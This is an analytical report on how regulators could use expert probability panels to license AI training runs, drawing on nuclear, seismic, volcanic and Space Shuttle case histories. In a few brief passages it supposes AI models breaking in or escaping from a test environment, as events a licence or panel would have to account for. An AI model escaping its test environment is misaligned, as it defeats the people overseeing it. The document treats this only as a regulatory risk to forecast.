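Taking the median of an odd number of answers removes one motive for lying. A member who only wants the result to match their own belief can't gain by lying, because if their belief is above the median, they can only move the median down, further from that belief. But a developer's employee who believes 3% and wants an approval can still gain by answering zero.

The logarithmic pool is vulnerable to very low answers. If one member of a ten-member panel says one in a billion instead of 3%, the pooled odds fall by a factor of 5.6.

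A regulator might still prefer the linear pool because it responds to serious warnings. It should then run the removal test on single members as well as groups, and question anyone whose removal would turn a refusal into an approval. Honest members will sometimes be questioned too, but that is a minor problem compared with letting one unexplained estimate determine the outcome.

### Paying for seed answers and for agreement

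The regulator can pay for accuracy on seed questions because it will learn the answers. This rewards preparation, but a member can answer every seed honestly and still lie about the target. Calibration weights also give a member who wants to sway the decision an extra reason to do well on the seeds, since accuracy there earns more weight. A member who believes the probability is 3% but reports 100% could raise the linear pool by 38.8 percentage points with 40% of the weight, compared with 9.7 points with 10%.

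*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) scores forecasters against other people's answers when there is no outcome to score against. The method divides skilled forecasters into two groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to research the question and answer honestly, each person's own best estimate is also the best prediction of that median.

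In a test of the idea, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, a few weeks ahead. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, and another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, the prizes went to people drawn at random. For best estimates, the median participant's standardised error score (lower is better) was −0.53 with accuracy prizes, −0.52 with matching prizes and −0.34 in the control group, so matching prizes worked about as well as accuracy prizes. They did somewhat worse for whole probability distributions, at −0.51 against −0.61, which is a drawback for a regulator concerned with the tails.

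These participants had no stake in the temperature or the price of oil. In the researchers' model, a forecaster dislikes straying from the truth, with strength α, and loses prize money for straying from the others' average, with strength π. If t is the forecaster's own estimate and m is the average that the forecaster expects from the others, the best answer is

f = (αt + πm)/(α + π)

The model assumes that everyone has unbiased information, so a member's own estimate (t) equals the average they expect from the others (m). But members know that they disagree about AI risk, so a bigger prize moves their answers further from what they believe. Someone who believes 3% and expects the others to average 0.5% should answer 1.75% if the two motives are equally strong, and 0.75% if the prize matters nine times as much.

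The choice of comparison group can largely determine the result. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, scoring the AI experts by how closely their answers matched the superforecasters' would have rewarded them for putting the chance of extinction at 0.38% instead of 3%.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may ignore private information if they expect the other group not to have it. Their remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. With five people, the chance is 59%. Splitting a ten-member licensing panel in half would therefore often penalise the one person who had spotted a flaw in the developer's safety plan.

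Forecasters can also win by agreeing on an answer that takes no work, such as zero. Karger and colleagues argue that this strategy fails if everyone knows that at least one participant always works hard, though friends on opposite teams could still coordinate. AI safety is a small field, so many panelists would have friends on the other team. The researchers had two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters use the method to rank pandemic policies by the deaths they would prevent. A regulator could rank safety measures in the same way, but shouldn't use peer scoring to produce the number that determines whether a licence is granted.

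### Reasons, names and secret limits

Requiring written reasons makes a large lie harder to defend. A member who answers 100% has to explain why a safe outcome is impossible. A small lie is easier to defend, because the same argument can support 3% or 4%. Karger and colleagues suggest that outside judges grade forecasters' reasons for logic and factual accuracy, which would reward effort without waiting for an outcome. But this would favour good writers, and the judges may have their own views about AI.

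Employers can pressure members who sign their answers, and even a friendly follow-up conversation like those after Anthropic's staff survey can influence people. InvestmentNews reported that traders and rate submitters at the LIBOR banks regularly breached the barriers meant to separate them. Anonymity protects members from retaliation, but it also protects a member who lies as a favour to an employer, because outsiders cannot ask that member for an explanation.

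A regulator could publish each panel member's answers and reasons under a permanent number and withhold the names for ten years. Outsiders could then notice if member 14's answers were always just above the limit, without knowing who member 14 is. If only one member comes from the industry, though, colleagues may guess which answers are theirs.

Sealing the answers until everyone has submitted makes it harder to calculate a small lie that would change the outcome. The tenth member in the table can work out that 4% is enough only by knowing roughly what the other nine will say. The IDEA protocol reveals some of this information because members discuss their first answers before giving their second. The regulator should therefore ask anyone whose answer moved sharply which argument changed their mind.

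Publishing the limit is better than keeping it secret. Boutilier finds that hiding the decision rule reduces experts' incentive to lie but doesn't remove it, because they can still guess where the limit is. Past decisions would soon help them guess, and an expert willing to answer 100% hardly needs to know the limit. Secrecy would also leave applicants without a standard to meet, and it would let officials choose a limit after seeing the answers unless they had deposited one with a court beforehand.

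Boutilier's own remedy is to compensate experts for decisions that hurt them. If a refusal would cost an engineer $500,000 in share value, the regulator would pay her $500,000 when it refused. She would then gain nothing by lying, but this payment alone wouldn't give her a reason to be careful. The regulator would also have to know her interests accurately. If it knew what each result was worth to her only to within a range of $10,000, she might still gain up to $20,000 by lying. Voters might object to paying a developer's staff for a refusal, and no payment can compensate someone who fears that the run will kill their children.

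### Rotation and shopping for panels

Rotation makes it harder for a company to court the people who will judge it. If the regulator drew ten members by lot from a standing pool of sixty after an application arrived, the company wouldn't know in advance whom to pressure.

Drawing a new panel for each application also gives a rejected developer another chance. If 80% of the possible panels would refuse a run, and each panel is drawn independently, a developer that applies five times has a 67% chance of at least one approval. The developer could make each application look new by changing the plan slightly. The regulator can prevent this by sending revised applications back to the original panel, which should approve them only if the changes make the run safer.

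Shopping for a favorable assessor is easiest when developers hire their own. Suppose five honest assessors' estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, as in the earlier example. The lowest of the five will typically put the odds of catastrophe at about a sixth of their true value. A developer that can choose its assessor after seeing all five estimates can get this low number without corrupting anyone. Assessors who often give low numbers will also win more business. It would be safer for the regulator to assign the assessor and collect the fee from the developer.

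A developer might still move the run to a country with a more lenient panel. A treaty could prevent this among its members by giving one international panel authority over all their frontier runs.

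## Expert panels in nuclear safety and seismic hazard

Nuclear plant regulators have used experts' probability estimates since the 1970s. Critical reviews, rival panels and real accidents have since tested some of those estimates.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of reactor accidents to help Congress decide whether to extend a law on liability for them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the study in 1975 and published it that October. The *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400, put the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 a year.

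The study team, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, worked this out from diagrams of how accidents develop. An event tree starts with one fault, such as a broken pipe, and traces what could follow. A fault tree starts with a failure and traces its possible causes. The team gave each step a probability, using records of equipment failures where it had them and engineers' judgment where it didn't. It then combined these probabilities to calculate the chance of a core melt, rather than estimating that chance directly.

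In its press release, the NRC put the annual risk that a reactor accident would kill someone living near a plant at one in five billion. After a congressman expressed misgivings about the study, particularly its summary, the NRC asked seven outside reviewers to examine it. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, chaired the group, which included critics and defenders of the study.

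Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study team had understated the uncertainty. The team had claimed its estimate was right to within a factor of five. The reviewers thought that factor was too small but couldn't say by how much. The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others, some of which lacked safety equipment that the two had.

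Their most striking example concerns the control rods that shut a reactor down. Suppose one rod fails once in 10,000 attempts. If three neighbouring rods fail independently, all three will fail together once in a trillion attempts. If 1% of single failures have a cause that disables all three, they will fail together once in a million attempts. The team didn't know which model was closer to the truth, so it took the geometric mean, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the team's procedure "boggles the mind". The team had in effect chosen a logarithmic pool over a linear one.

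The reviewers also checked the team's estimate of how often the shutdown system would fail against operating experience. During a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany, operators had found that the system didn't work. It was the only such failure in 659 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). From this, they calculated that the system would fail about 6 times in every 100,000 times it was needed, four to five times the team's estimate.

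The reviewers accepted subjective probabilities in principle, comparing them to the odds at a racetrack, where experienced people's judgments match the results closely over time. They trusted engineers' judgments about familiar kinds of equipment, but urged extra caution about events nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. The same caution applies to estimates of an AI catastrophe, which nobody has experienced either.

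The NRC accepted the findings in January 1979. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff not to use the study's probabilities as the principal basis for any regulatory decision and to check whether past licensing decisions had relied on them. Staff could still use the probabilities to compare designs. An approval threshold for AI would depend on an absolute estimate of risk, the kind of figure the NRC told its staff not to rely on.

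Reviewers who thought the study too pessimistic agreed that it understated the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the mean was most likely 12 times too high and that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in 659 reactor-years is about 3%. At five times that rate, the top of the team's range, the chance is 15%. One accident isn't enough to determine which rate was right, but it gave no reason to trust the team's narrow range.

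The team's ranking of dangers proved more reliable. The team had identified sudden disturbances, small leaks of coolant and human error as important causes of accidents, and in 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to these causes. All three contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, where the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling.

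The study also led to at least one repair. The team found that a problem with check valves, which stop water from flowing backwards, was the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one of the two reactors it studied. By 1978 engineers had dealt with the problem in the affected plants. They could see that the valves needed fixing without knowing the exact probability of a core melt.

### Seven panels for five plants

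The NRC's next major study, *Severe Accident Risks*, usually known as NUREG-1150, covered five plants and used a much more careful procedure for questioning experts. The final version came out in December 1990. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150*, the study's analysts designed the procedure in response to criticism from the Lewis group and a later committee's comments on the 1987 draft. Herbert Kouts, who led that committee, had also been a member of the Lewis group.

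The analysts set up seven panels of three to ten experts. They looked for people with recognised expertise, shown for example by their publications, and drew each panel from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors. The panels considered only questions that mattered a lot to the risk and lacked widely accepted data. The experts could add or drop questions if they disagreed with the analysts' list.

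Specialists in decision analysis first trained the experts to express their knowledge as probability distributions and warned them about overconfidence. The experts practised on almanac questions, which are general-knowledge questions with known answers, and saw how well they had done. The almanac questions resembled seed questions, but the analysts didn't compute weights from the results.

After presentations that often lasted several days, the experts had one to four months to work on their own. The analysts suggested ways of breaking each question into parts with a logic tree, but the experts could choose other ways, look for more data or run their own calculations. Each panel then met again to discuss methods, but the members didn't reveal their numbers because the analysts worried that people would unconsciously adjust their answers to fit in. In the IDEA protocol, by contrast, experts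 see one another's first estimates before giving their second.

Each expert then gave their numbers in a private interview, usually with one analyst trained in elicitation and another who knew the technical subject. The analysts averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights and explained that many studies had found this simple method performed best. Most of the tests that favour weighting experts by calibration came later. Finally, each expert checked the written record of their answers and reasons.

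To turn these distributions into an estimate of risk, the analysts ran about 200 calculations for most of the plants. Each calculation used a different set of plausible values for the uncertain quantities, so the results formed a distribution of risk instead of a single number.

Some critics of the 1987 draft argued that studies of severe accidents contradicted each other too much to support any conclusion. The NRC replied that these contradictions were one reason for using probability distributions and expert judgment. The contradictions do justify recording a wide range, but they don't show that the range is wide enough.

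The final distributions still left out some important uncertainties. The analysts didn't have time to include uncertainty about what happens outside the plant, apart from the weather. In the main calculation, for example, they assumed that 99.5% of people within ten miles would join an evacuation. The NRC also advised caution about any estimated risk at or below one in 10 million per reactor-year, because events the analysts hadn't studied might matter more.

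The NRC intended to use the results in its policy on severe accidents, including guidance for examining individual plants and decisions about which safety problems to study first. The panels weren't deciding whether to license the five plants, all of which were already operating.

### What a newer calculation can validate

In 2012 the NRC published the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), new calculations for two of the five plants, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia. The project team calculated the risks of early death from radiation sickness and later death from cancer.

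NUREG-1150 estimated an average of about two early deaths per million years of operation at Surry from accidents that start inside the plant. SOARCA found essentially no risk of early death in the accidents it studied. In its models, less radioactive material escaped, and it escaped later, which gave people more time to evacuate.

Some of this difference reflects better knowledge. One question for the 1990 panels was what would happen if molten fuel sprayed out of the reactor vessel under high pressure and heated the air in the surrounding containment building. Experiments and calculations conflicted, and the experts concluded that the pressure could reach several times the building's design pressure. They were still fairly confident that the buildings at the Surry and Zion plants would survive all but the highest pressures. Scale-model experiments in the 1990s supported this judgment. Researchers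 could test it without waiting for an accident because the analysts had asked about a physical process, not only the total risk.

The lower risk doesn't show that the 1990 panels overestimated the total. The SOARCA team studied only a few types of accident and generally left out those less likely than one in a million a year. Rare, violent accidents are the most likely to cause early deaths, so leaving them out may explain part of the decrease. Both results also come from computer models, so they could have shared a mistake even if they had agreed.

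In the 2011 Fukushima accident, three reactors similar to those at Peach Bottom lost power and their cores melted, but nobody died of radiation sickness. This fits the SOARCA team's description of slow releases, but one accident is weak evidence of how often such accidents happen. A single tsunami disabled all three reactors, which also shows the danger of treating failures as independent.

The operating record can rule out only large errors in estimates of how often core damage occurs. American plants have run for roughly 3,500 reactor-years since 1990 without a core melt. If the rate were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of such a record would be about 3%. At 1 in 10,000 it would be 70%, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be 97%. The record is strong evidence against the highest rate, but it hardly distinguishes between the other two.

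### Two panels and the same earthquakes

Experts disagreed more sharply about earthquakes. A seismic hazard curve gives the yearly probability that the shaking at a site will exceed each level of strength. Strong earthquakes are rare east of the Rocky Mountains, so nobody can draw the curve from local records alone. Experts have to judge where earthquakes can start, how often they will happen, and how quickly the shaking weakens with distance.

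In the 1980s, two groups made such estimates for many of the same plants. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked for the NRC. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which power companies fund, organised its earth scientists into six teams. The NRC later noted significant differences between the two studies' mean hazards and between experts within each study.

The choice of hazard curves can change which danger looks most urgent. For the Millstone 3 plant in Connecticut, NRC staff estimated that earthquakes would damage the core 6 times in a million years using the plant owner's hazard curves, and 100 times using an early set of Livermore's curves. In a NUREG-1150 example that uses a Livermore curve, the NRC estimated that earthquakes would damage the core 190 times in a million years, compared with 41 times for failures that start inside the plant.

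One of Livermore's five experts on ground motion had a large effect on the laboratory's mean, because that expert used a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others' models did. If four experts put the yearly probability of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the equally weighted mean is about 1 in 4,800, more than 20 times the other four's estimate. The median is still 1 in 100,000. In the real studies, the medians were much closer to each other than the means were.

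Analysts also calculated Livermore's results without the fifth expert. Energy Research, Inc., an NRC contractor, used a four-expert version of the 1989 results when it compared them with later ones. Leaving the expert out showed how much the results depended on one person, but this kind of test can't show whether that person was wrong.

In the early 1990s, Livermore again questioned its experts on earthquake frequency and ground motion, paying particular attention to how they expressed uncertainty. The NRC published the revised estimates alongside Livermore's 1989 estimates and EPRI's. Livermore's new mean hazard estimates were substantially lower than those from 1989 and much closer to EPRI's.

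This was fairer than questioning only the expert whose answer had caused the trouble, whereas Anthropic followed up only with the five employees whose survey answers implied more risk. But by the second round, everyone involved knew that Livermore's estimates were higher than EPRI's. Some of the convergence may have come from better questions and some from pressure to agree, and we can't tell from the new estimates how much came from each.

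### The SSHAC guidance

The NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI then paid for a committee to recommend how such studies should use experts. Robert Budnitz, another former member of the Lewis group, chaired the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The committee released its guidance in April 1997 after four years of deliberation, according to USGS's *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (2009).

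Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that the main pitfalls were procedural rather than technical. They wanted a study to represent the range of views that well-informed specialists would hold if they had all examined the evidence, so a panel member has to do more than defend a favourite model.

The guidance separates several roles. Proponents argue for a particular model, and resource experts explain data. Evaluators consider all the models, including those they dislike, and judge how much support each has. An integrator or team of integrators is responsible for the final distribution and for explaining it. In the old Livermore study, one person could act as both proponent and evaluator of the same model.

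Studies fall into four levels, each more complex and expensive than the last. At Level 1, an integrator mainly reviews the literature. At Level 2, the integrator also contacts researchers. Level 3 adds workshops where researchers present their data and challenge one another's models. At Level 4, each evaluator on a panel makes a separate assessment, and a facilitator combines the assessments.

The committee was wary of formulas that automatically combine experts' answers. It preferred to make equal weights reasonable by giving all the experts the same data and having them defend their assessments. The integrator could still use unequal weights with a written justification. One argument for this flexibility is that equal weights on a panel of five give one member's unusual view 20% of the weight, even if only 1% of specialists hold it. The table applies both weights to the invented example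 above.

| Weight given to the fifth expert | Mean yearly probability of dangerous shaking |
|---|---|
| 20% (equal weights) | About 1 in 4,800 |
| 1% | About 1 in 50,000 |
| None | 1 in 100,000 |

An integrator can therefore change the answer tenfold by deciding how many specialists would agree with one panel member. The written justification lets reviewers challenge that decision. But without seed questions, nobody can measure whether the integrator's judgment is better than a formula, and specialists as a group may be wrong. *Summary and Conclusions*, from the National Research Council's review of the guidance, praised the guidance's "substantial contributions" and described its central theme as how to elicit and aggregate expert opinion.

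An AI regulator would have more trouble using this approach. Seismologists roughly agree on who belongs to their field, but an integrator representing informed opinion on AI risk would first have to decide whose opinion counts. Separating the roles would still be useful. A safety researcher and a developer's engineer could argue as proponents before other people gave the probabilities.

SSHAC studies have had regulatory consequences. NRC rules require applicants for new reactors to address the uncertainty in estimates of the earthquake that the plant must withstand, and the NRC has issued detailed guidance on using the SSHAC process to do this. After Fukushima, the NRC required existing plants to reassess their earthquake hazards. Plants in the central and eastern United States used a model of earthquake sources from a SSHAC study, and some then had to do more detailed risk analyses.

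The choice between the mean and the median still matters, because a single expert can raise a mean hazard curve much more than a median one. The NRC used mean curves when it checked what newer hazard estimates implied for 96 operating reactors in the same region.

Real earthquakes provide only a weak check on these studies. In August 2011 an earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna plant more strongly, at some frequencies, than its designers had planned for. The plant shut down safely. Suppose eastern plants had accumulated about 2,000 site-years by then. If shaking beyond the design level happens once in 10,000 years at an average site, the chance of exactly one case is 16%. If it happens once in 1,000 years, the chance is 27%. A single case is therefore less than twice as likely under the higher rate, even though that rate is ten times the lower one.

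### Volcanoes at Yucca Mountain

The US government planned to bury highly radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain, in a part of Nevada with small, young volcanoes. In 1996 a panel of ten experts estimated how often a dike, a sheet of rising magma, would cut through the site. According to Coppersmith, who worked on the project, this was one of the first uses of the SSHAC approach.

The experts differed about which past eruptions to count, where future ones might happen and whether the rate was changing. The analysts built a logic tree of these possibilities for each expert and published each result separately. Coppersmith, Jenni and colleagues report that the combined distribution ran from one in 10 million to one in 10 billion a year, with a mean of 1.6 in 100 million.

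Federal rules let the Department of Energy leave out of its safety analysis any event with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, or about one in 100 million a year. The panel's mean was 1.6 times this limit, so the department had to calculate what an eruption would do to the waste. The panel's range ran from a hundredth of the limit to ten times the limit, so summarising the same answers differently might have removed volcanoes from the analysis.

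Nobody can observe the site for long enough to check the panel's mean rate of one in 60 million years, but the geological record can rule out much higher rates. Some researchers argued that dikes might cut through the site as often as once in a million years. At that rate, about five should have done so in the past 5 million years, the period the panel concentrated on, compared with 0.08 at the panel's mean rate. Other researchers replied that rates above one in 5 million years were inconsistent with the absence of known dikes within the site.

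The panel's experts had allowed for at least a few undiscovered volcanoes under the sediment in nearby basins. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* describes how an aerial magnetic survey, completed in 1999, raised the possibility of more buried volcanoes. The Department of Energy investigated further and commissioned a new assessment, which it documented in *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008). An AI regulator would have to repeat its elicitation much sooner, because new models provide new evidence within months.

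The department applied for a licence in 2008, but the government later stopped funding the project and the NRC never made a final decision. The panel's estimate therefore changed what the department had to analyse, but didn't determine whether the department got a licence.

### The joint European and American studies

In the 1990s the NRC and the European Commission worked together on the uncertainties that NUREG-1150 had left out. Each had a program, MACCS in the United States and COSYMA in Europe, for predicting what happens after radioactive material leaves a plant. The programs needed values for hundreds of uncertain quantities, such as how far particles drift before they settle.

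*Probabilistic Accident Consequence Uncertainty* describes eight panels of experts from both sides of the Atlantic, which covered the spread of radioactive material through the air, its behaviour on the ground, its passage through food, the doses people would receive and the effects on health. The European Commission reports that two panels, each with eight experts, covered spread through the air and deposition. In total, the project's experts were asked 1,920 questions.

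The organisers built on the NUREG-1150 procedure but asked the experts about physical quantities that were measurable, at least in principle. An expert might not know the right value for a setting in the MACCS computer model, but could estimate the concentration of a gas a given distance downwind of its source. The analysts then worked out which settings matched the answers. This let experts who distrusted the model take part, and let other modellers use the results.

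Measurable quantities also made seed questions possible. For example, researchers can study how a plume spreads by releasing a harmless tracer gas and measuring it downwind. Predicting those measurements takes the same knowledge as answering the target questions. Seed questions about AI benchmark scores are a much weaker match for target questions about catastrophe.

On these seeds, calibration weights generally scored better than equal weights on both calibration and information. Two other schemes, one based on experts' social networks and one on the likelihood each expert gave to the true answers, scored between the two. The test was in-sample, which favours calibration weights.

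The project nevertheless used equal weights for its main results. The organisers had chosen the panels to balance different groups, and equal weights preserved that balance. A regulator may have a good political reason to do the same, even when it has seed questions that clearly resemble the target questions. If one country's experts received most of the weight in an international AI panel, other governments might reject the result however well those experts had scored. But equal weights also let experts who scored badly keep their influence, so the regulator should at least publish the result with calibration weights too and say whether using those weights would have changed the decision.

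## Expert panels on volcanoes and space launches

Core melts and large earthquakes are so rare that decades of operation barely test experts' estimates of them. Volcanologists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat made forecasts that could be checked within a year, and NASA flew the Space Shuttle often enough to show that some estimates of its failure rate were badly wrong.

### Forecasting an eruption on Montserrat

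The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat began erupting in July 1995 after about 400 quiet years. Its worst danger is the pyroclastic flow, an avalanche of hot gas and ash that kills nearly everyone in its path. The eruption destroyed the main town, and the island's population fell from about 12,000 to just over 4,000. Officials needed to know which areas to evacuate, but the scientists disagreed about what the volcano would do next.

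Volcanologists had handled a similar disagreement badly on nearby Guadeloupe in 1976. The authorities evacuated part of the island for months, the feared eruption never came, and the scientists quarrelled in public. This experience led Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo to suggest using Cooke's Classical Model in future crises. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) recounts how the model was first tested in a volcanic emergency on Montserrat.

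More than seventy scientists and support staff worked at the island's volcano observatory during the first ten years, and nearly all took part in an elicitation at some point. They included local technicians, whose views would probably have been ignored in a traditional hierarchy even though many had watched the eruption more closely than the visiting scientists. Including almost everyone also prevented officials from choosing a panel for its opinions.

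The organisers hurriedly wrote a few seed questions in the first weeks of the crisis. One was about the percentage of deaths worldwide that pyroclastic flows had caused, and another was about the published cost of a well-known evacuation. The organisers wanted to test reasoning about hazards rather than scholarship, although someone who had read the right paper would have had an advantage.

The best score was 48,000 times the worst. Aspinall could reduce this ratio to about 27 by treating the seeds as if there were only a third as many. Calleo recommends the same kind of adjustment when seeds share a cause, but Aspinall's reason was that the people who have to rely on a panel find less extreme weights easier to accept. The adjustment also widened the pooled ranges, because people with low scores gained influence.

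A panel appointed by the British government made its first full risk assessment in December 1997, six months after a pyroclastic flow killed nineteen people. A Scientific Advisory Committee replaced the panel in 2003 and usually met every six months. Its members reviewed the observatory's data and then estimated the probabilities of 10 to 30 events, typically over the next year (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015, *Risk assessment case history*). A computer simulation combined these probabilities with the number of people living in each area to estimate how many might die.

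The table shows results from the December 1997 assessment, which the Montserrat Volcano Observatory published. Area 1 is the safest part of the island, and area 5, which was already empty, is the most dangerous.

| Where people live | Chance of at least one death in six months | Chance of 50 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Areas 1 to 4, as in December 1997 | 9–13% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Areas 1 to 3 | 0.35–0.5% | 0.2% |
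| Areas 1 and 2 | 0.18–0.22% | 0.03% |
| Area 1 only | 0.12–0.15% | 0.02% |

Evacuating area 4, where only 134 people lived, would make a death about 25 times less likely, but it would do much less to prevent a mass disaster. To bring the chance of 50 deaths well below 0.2%, officials would also have to evacuate area 3, where more than 600 people lived. An AI regulator needs this kind of table, with a separate estimate for each option and each size of harm.

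The estimates' influence on the evacuation zones is harder to determine. The observatory, not the committee, recommended changes to the island's hazard level, and officials never formally told the committee why they moved a boundary. Aspinall and Wadge could link few if any of these decisions directly to the committee's advice, though most were consistent with it. Montserrat also had no agreed limit on tolerable risk, so the committee's probabilities never triggered a decision automatically.

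The volcano killed nobody between June 1997 and 2014, when Aspinall and Wadge's study ended. Both had worked on the assessments, and they give some of the credit to restrictions that followed the committee's advice, because several later flows travelled towards populated areas. That is plausible, but cautious officials with good monitoring data might have drawn the same boundaries without formal elicitation.

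### How good were the forecasts?

A typical question was how likely it was that the next significant development, within a year, would be lava starting to flow again. The committee once put this probability at 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%. *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) compares 110 such forecasts with what the volcano did.

He used the Brier skill score, which compares a forecast's Brier score, B, with the score of an uninformed baseline, B₀:

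skill = 1 − B/B₀

A positive score means that a forecast beat the baseline, and 84 of the committee's 110 forecasts (76%) did. Of the 75 forecasts about threats to life, 61 beat the baseline (81%, although Aspinall and Wadge give 83%). Some of the failures concerned important life-threatening events. Aspinall describes the committee as cautious about these, which is the better way to err for public safety.

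These percentages are less impressive than they look. Aspinall's formula for the baseline score is o(1 − o), where o is how often the event normally happens, so the baseline is 0.16 if o is 20%. Someone who knows nothing about the volcano and always says 20% gets a Brier score of 0.04 whenever the event doesn't happen. If Aspinall applied the formula to each forecast separately, as his counts suggest, that person would beat the baseline 80% of the time. Their average skill over many forecasts would still be zero, so the average would be much more informative than how often they beat the baseline.

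Aspinall and Wadge also report that no hazard had surprised the scientists and no event had exceeded their scenarios. This is better evidence that the committee was asking the right questions, which a panel on AI could easily fail to do.

None of this shows that calibration weights helped. Testing this would require scoring equally weighted forecasts of the same events. Colson and Cooke left Montserrat out of their comparison because its panels shared so many members that the results wouldn't have been independent.

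### Aspinall's case for the method

In January 2010 Aspinall argued in *Nature* that other fields should adopt the Classical Model. Resources for the Future's *The Cooke Method* (2010) summarises the article. In an emergency, he wrote, a single chief scientist usually gives the advice and feels pressure to be extremely cautious. A committee that gives everyone one vote assumes that all its members are equally informed and proficient, and free of bias. Forcing them to agree hides the uncertainty that officials need to know about. On Montserrat, a group of volcanologists could give officials the percentage chance of a violent explosion within two hours.

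Speed helps a regulator with an application waiting. But Aspinall recommends the method mainly when there is no other sensible way to make the decision, and two of his later examples show its limits.

For a compensation claim by Kuwait, experts estimated how many people had died from health effects of the first Gulf War. Their individual estimates ranged from 13 to 2,874. Weighting the experts by calibration gave 35 deaths, and weighting them equally gave 82. The UN commission judging the claim refused to admit the evidence because it was "not actual data". A developer denied approval for a training run could raise the same objection in court, so a licensing law should state that the regulator may rely on elicited probabilities.

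The second concerns XMRV, a virus that some researchers had linked to chronic fatigue syndrome. A panel that had answered seed questions estimated that 1 in 279 American adults carried it. Later research showed that XMRV was a laboratory contaminant and that the reported human infections were false. Seed questions can measure how well experts judge uncertainty within their field's assumptions, but may not reveal that a shared assumption is wrong.

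### Why volcanoes are easier than AI

The Montserrat committee worked in unusually good conditions for testing forecasts. Most questions had answers within a year, and the committee could use those answers at later meetings. Instruments monitored the volcano continuously, and other eruptions provided base rates, such as the average duration of five years for 167 historical eruptions of a similar type. Officials' decisions also had no effect on the volcano, so people could still check a forecast after an evacuation, whereas refusing a training run prevents anyone from checking the forecast about it.

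Questions about recurring events, such as break-ins and escapes by AI models, are fairly similar to the committee's questions. A catastrophe that kills a million people is more like the enormous eruptions that the volcanologists found hardest to judge. The volcano had produced nothing of that size in about 30,000 years, and the scientists didn't know whether it could. Their success with ordinary flows and explosions doesn't show that they estimated the probabilities of enormous eruptions correctly.

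An AI regulator could immediately copy one of the committee's rules. Aspinall and Wadge consider an assessment valid only until the next significant event, even if it was meant to last a year. A training licence could likewise lapse if one of the developer's models escaped from a test environment before the run began, and the panel would then have to repeat its assessment.

### The Space Shuttle

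The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The working engineers gave the higher figures and the managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

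Feynman also ran a small elicitation, which he describes in his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988). He asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that a flight would fail because of an engine failure. Two engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, and the third's was 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said 1 in 100,000.

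His appendix gives a fuller set of estimates for the main engines.

| Who gave the estimate | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers were closer in their estimates to NASA's managers than to NASA's engineers, so technical training alone doesn't explain the differences. The most worried person may have overestimated the risk. No main engine failure ever destroyed a Shuttle, and the chance of that record would be about 7% if the risk had been 2 in 100 per flight, compared with 64% at 1 in 300.

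The Shuttle's flight record is enough to reject the managers' figure for the whole vehicle. NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two, Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th. If every flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of at least two losses would be 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, that chance would be about one in a million.

The engineers may still have been too optimistic about the early flights. Near the end of the programme, NASA's safety analysts took their latest risk model and removed the benefit of later repairs and improvements. They concluded that the early flights had carried a risk of roughly 1 in 10, and the last ones about 1 in 90. The analysts had the advantage of knowing about both accidents, and the flight record can't confirm the early figure, because the chance of 24 successful flights followed by a loss is about 0.8%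 whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

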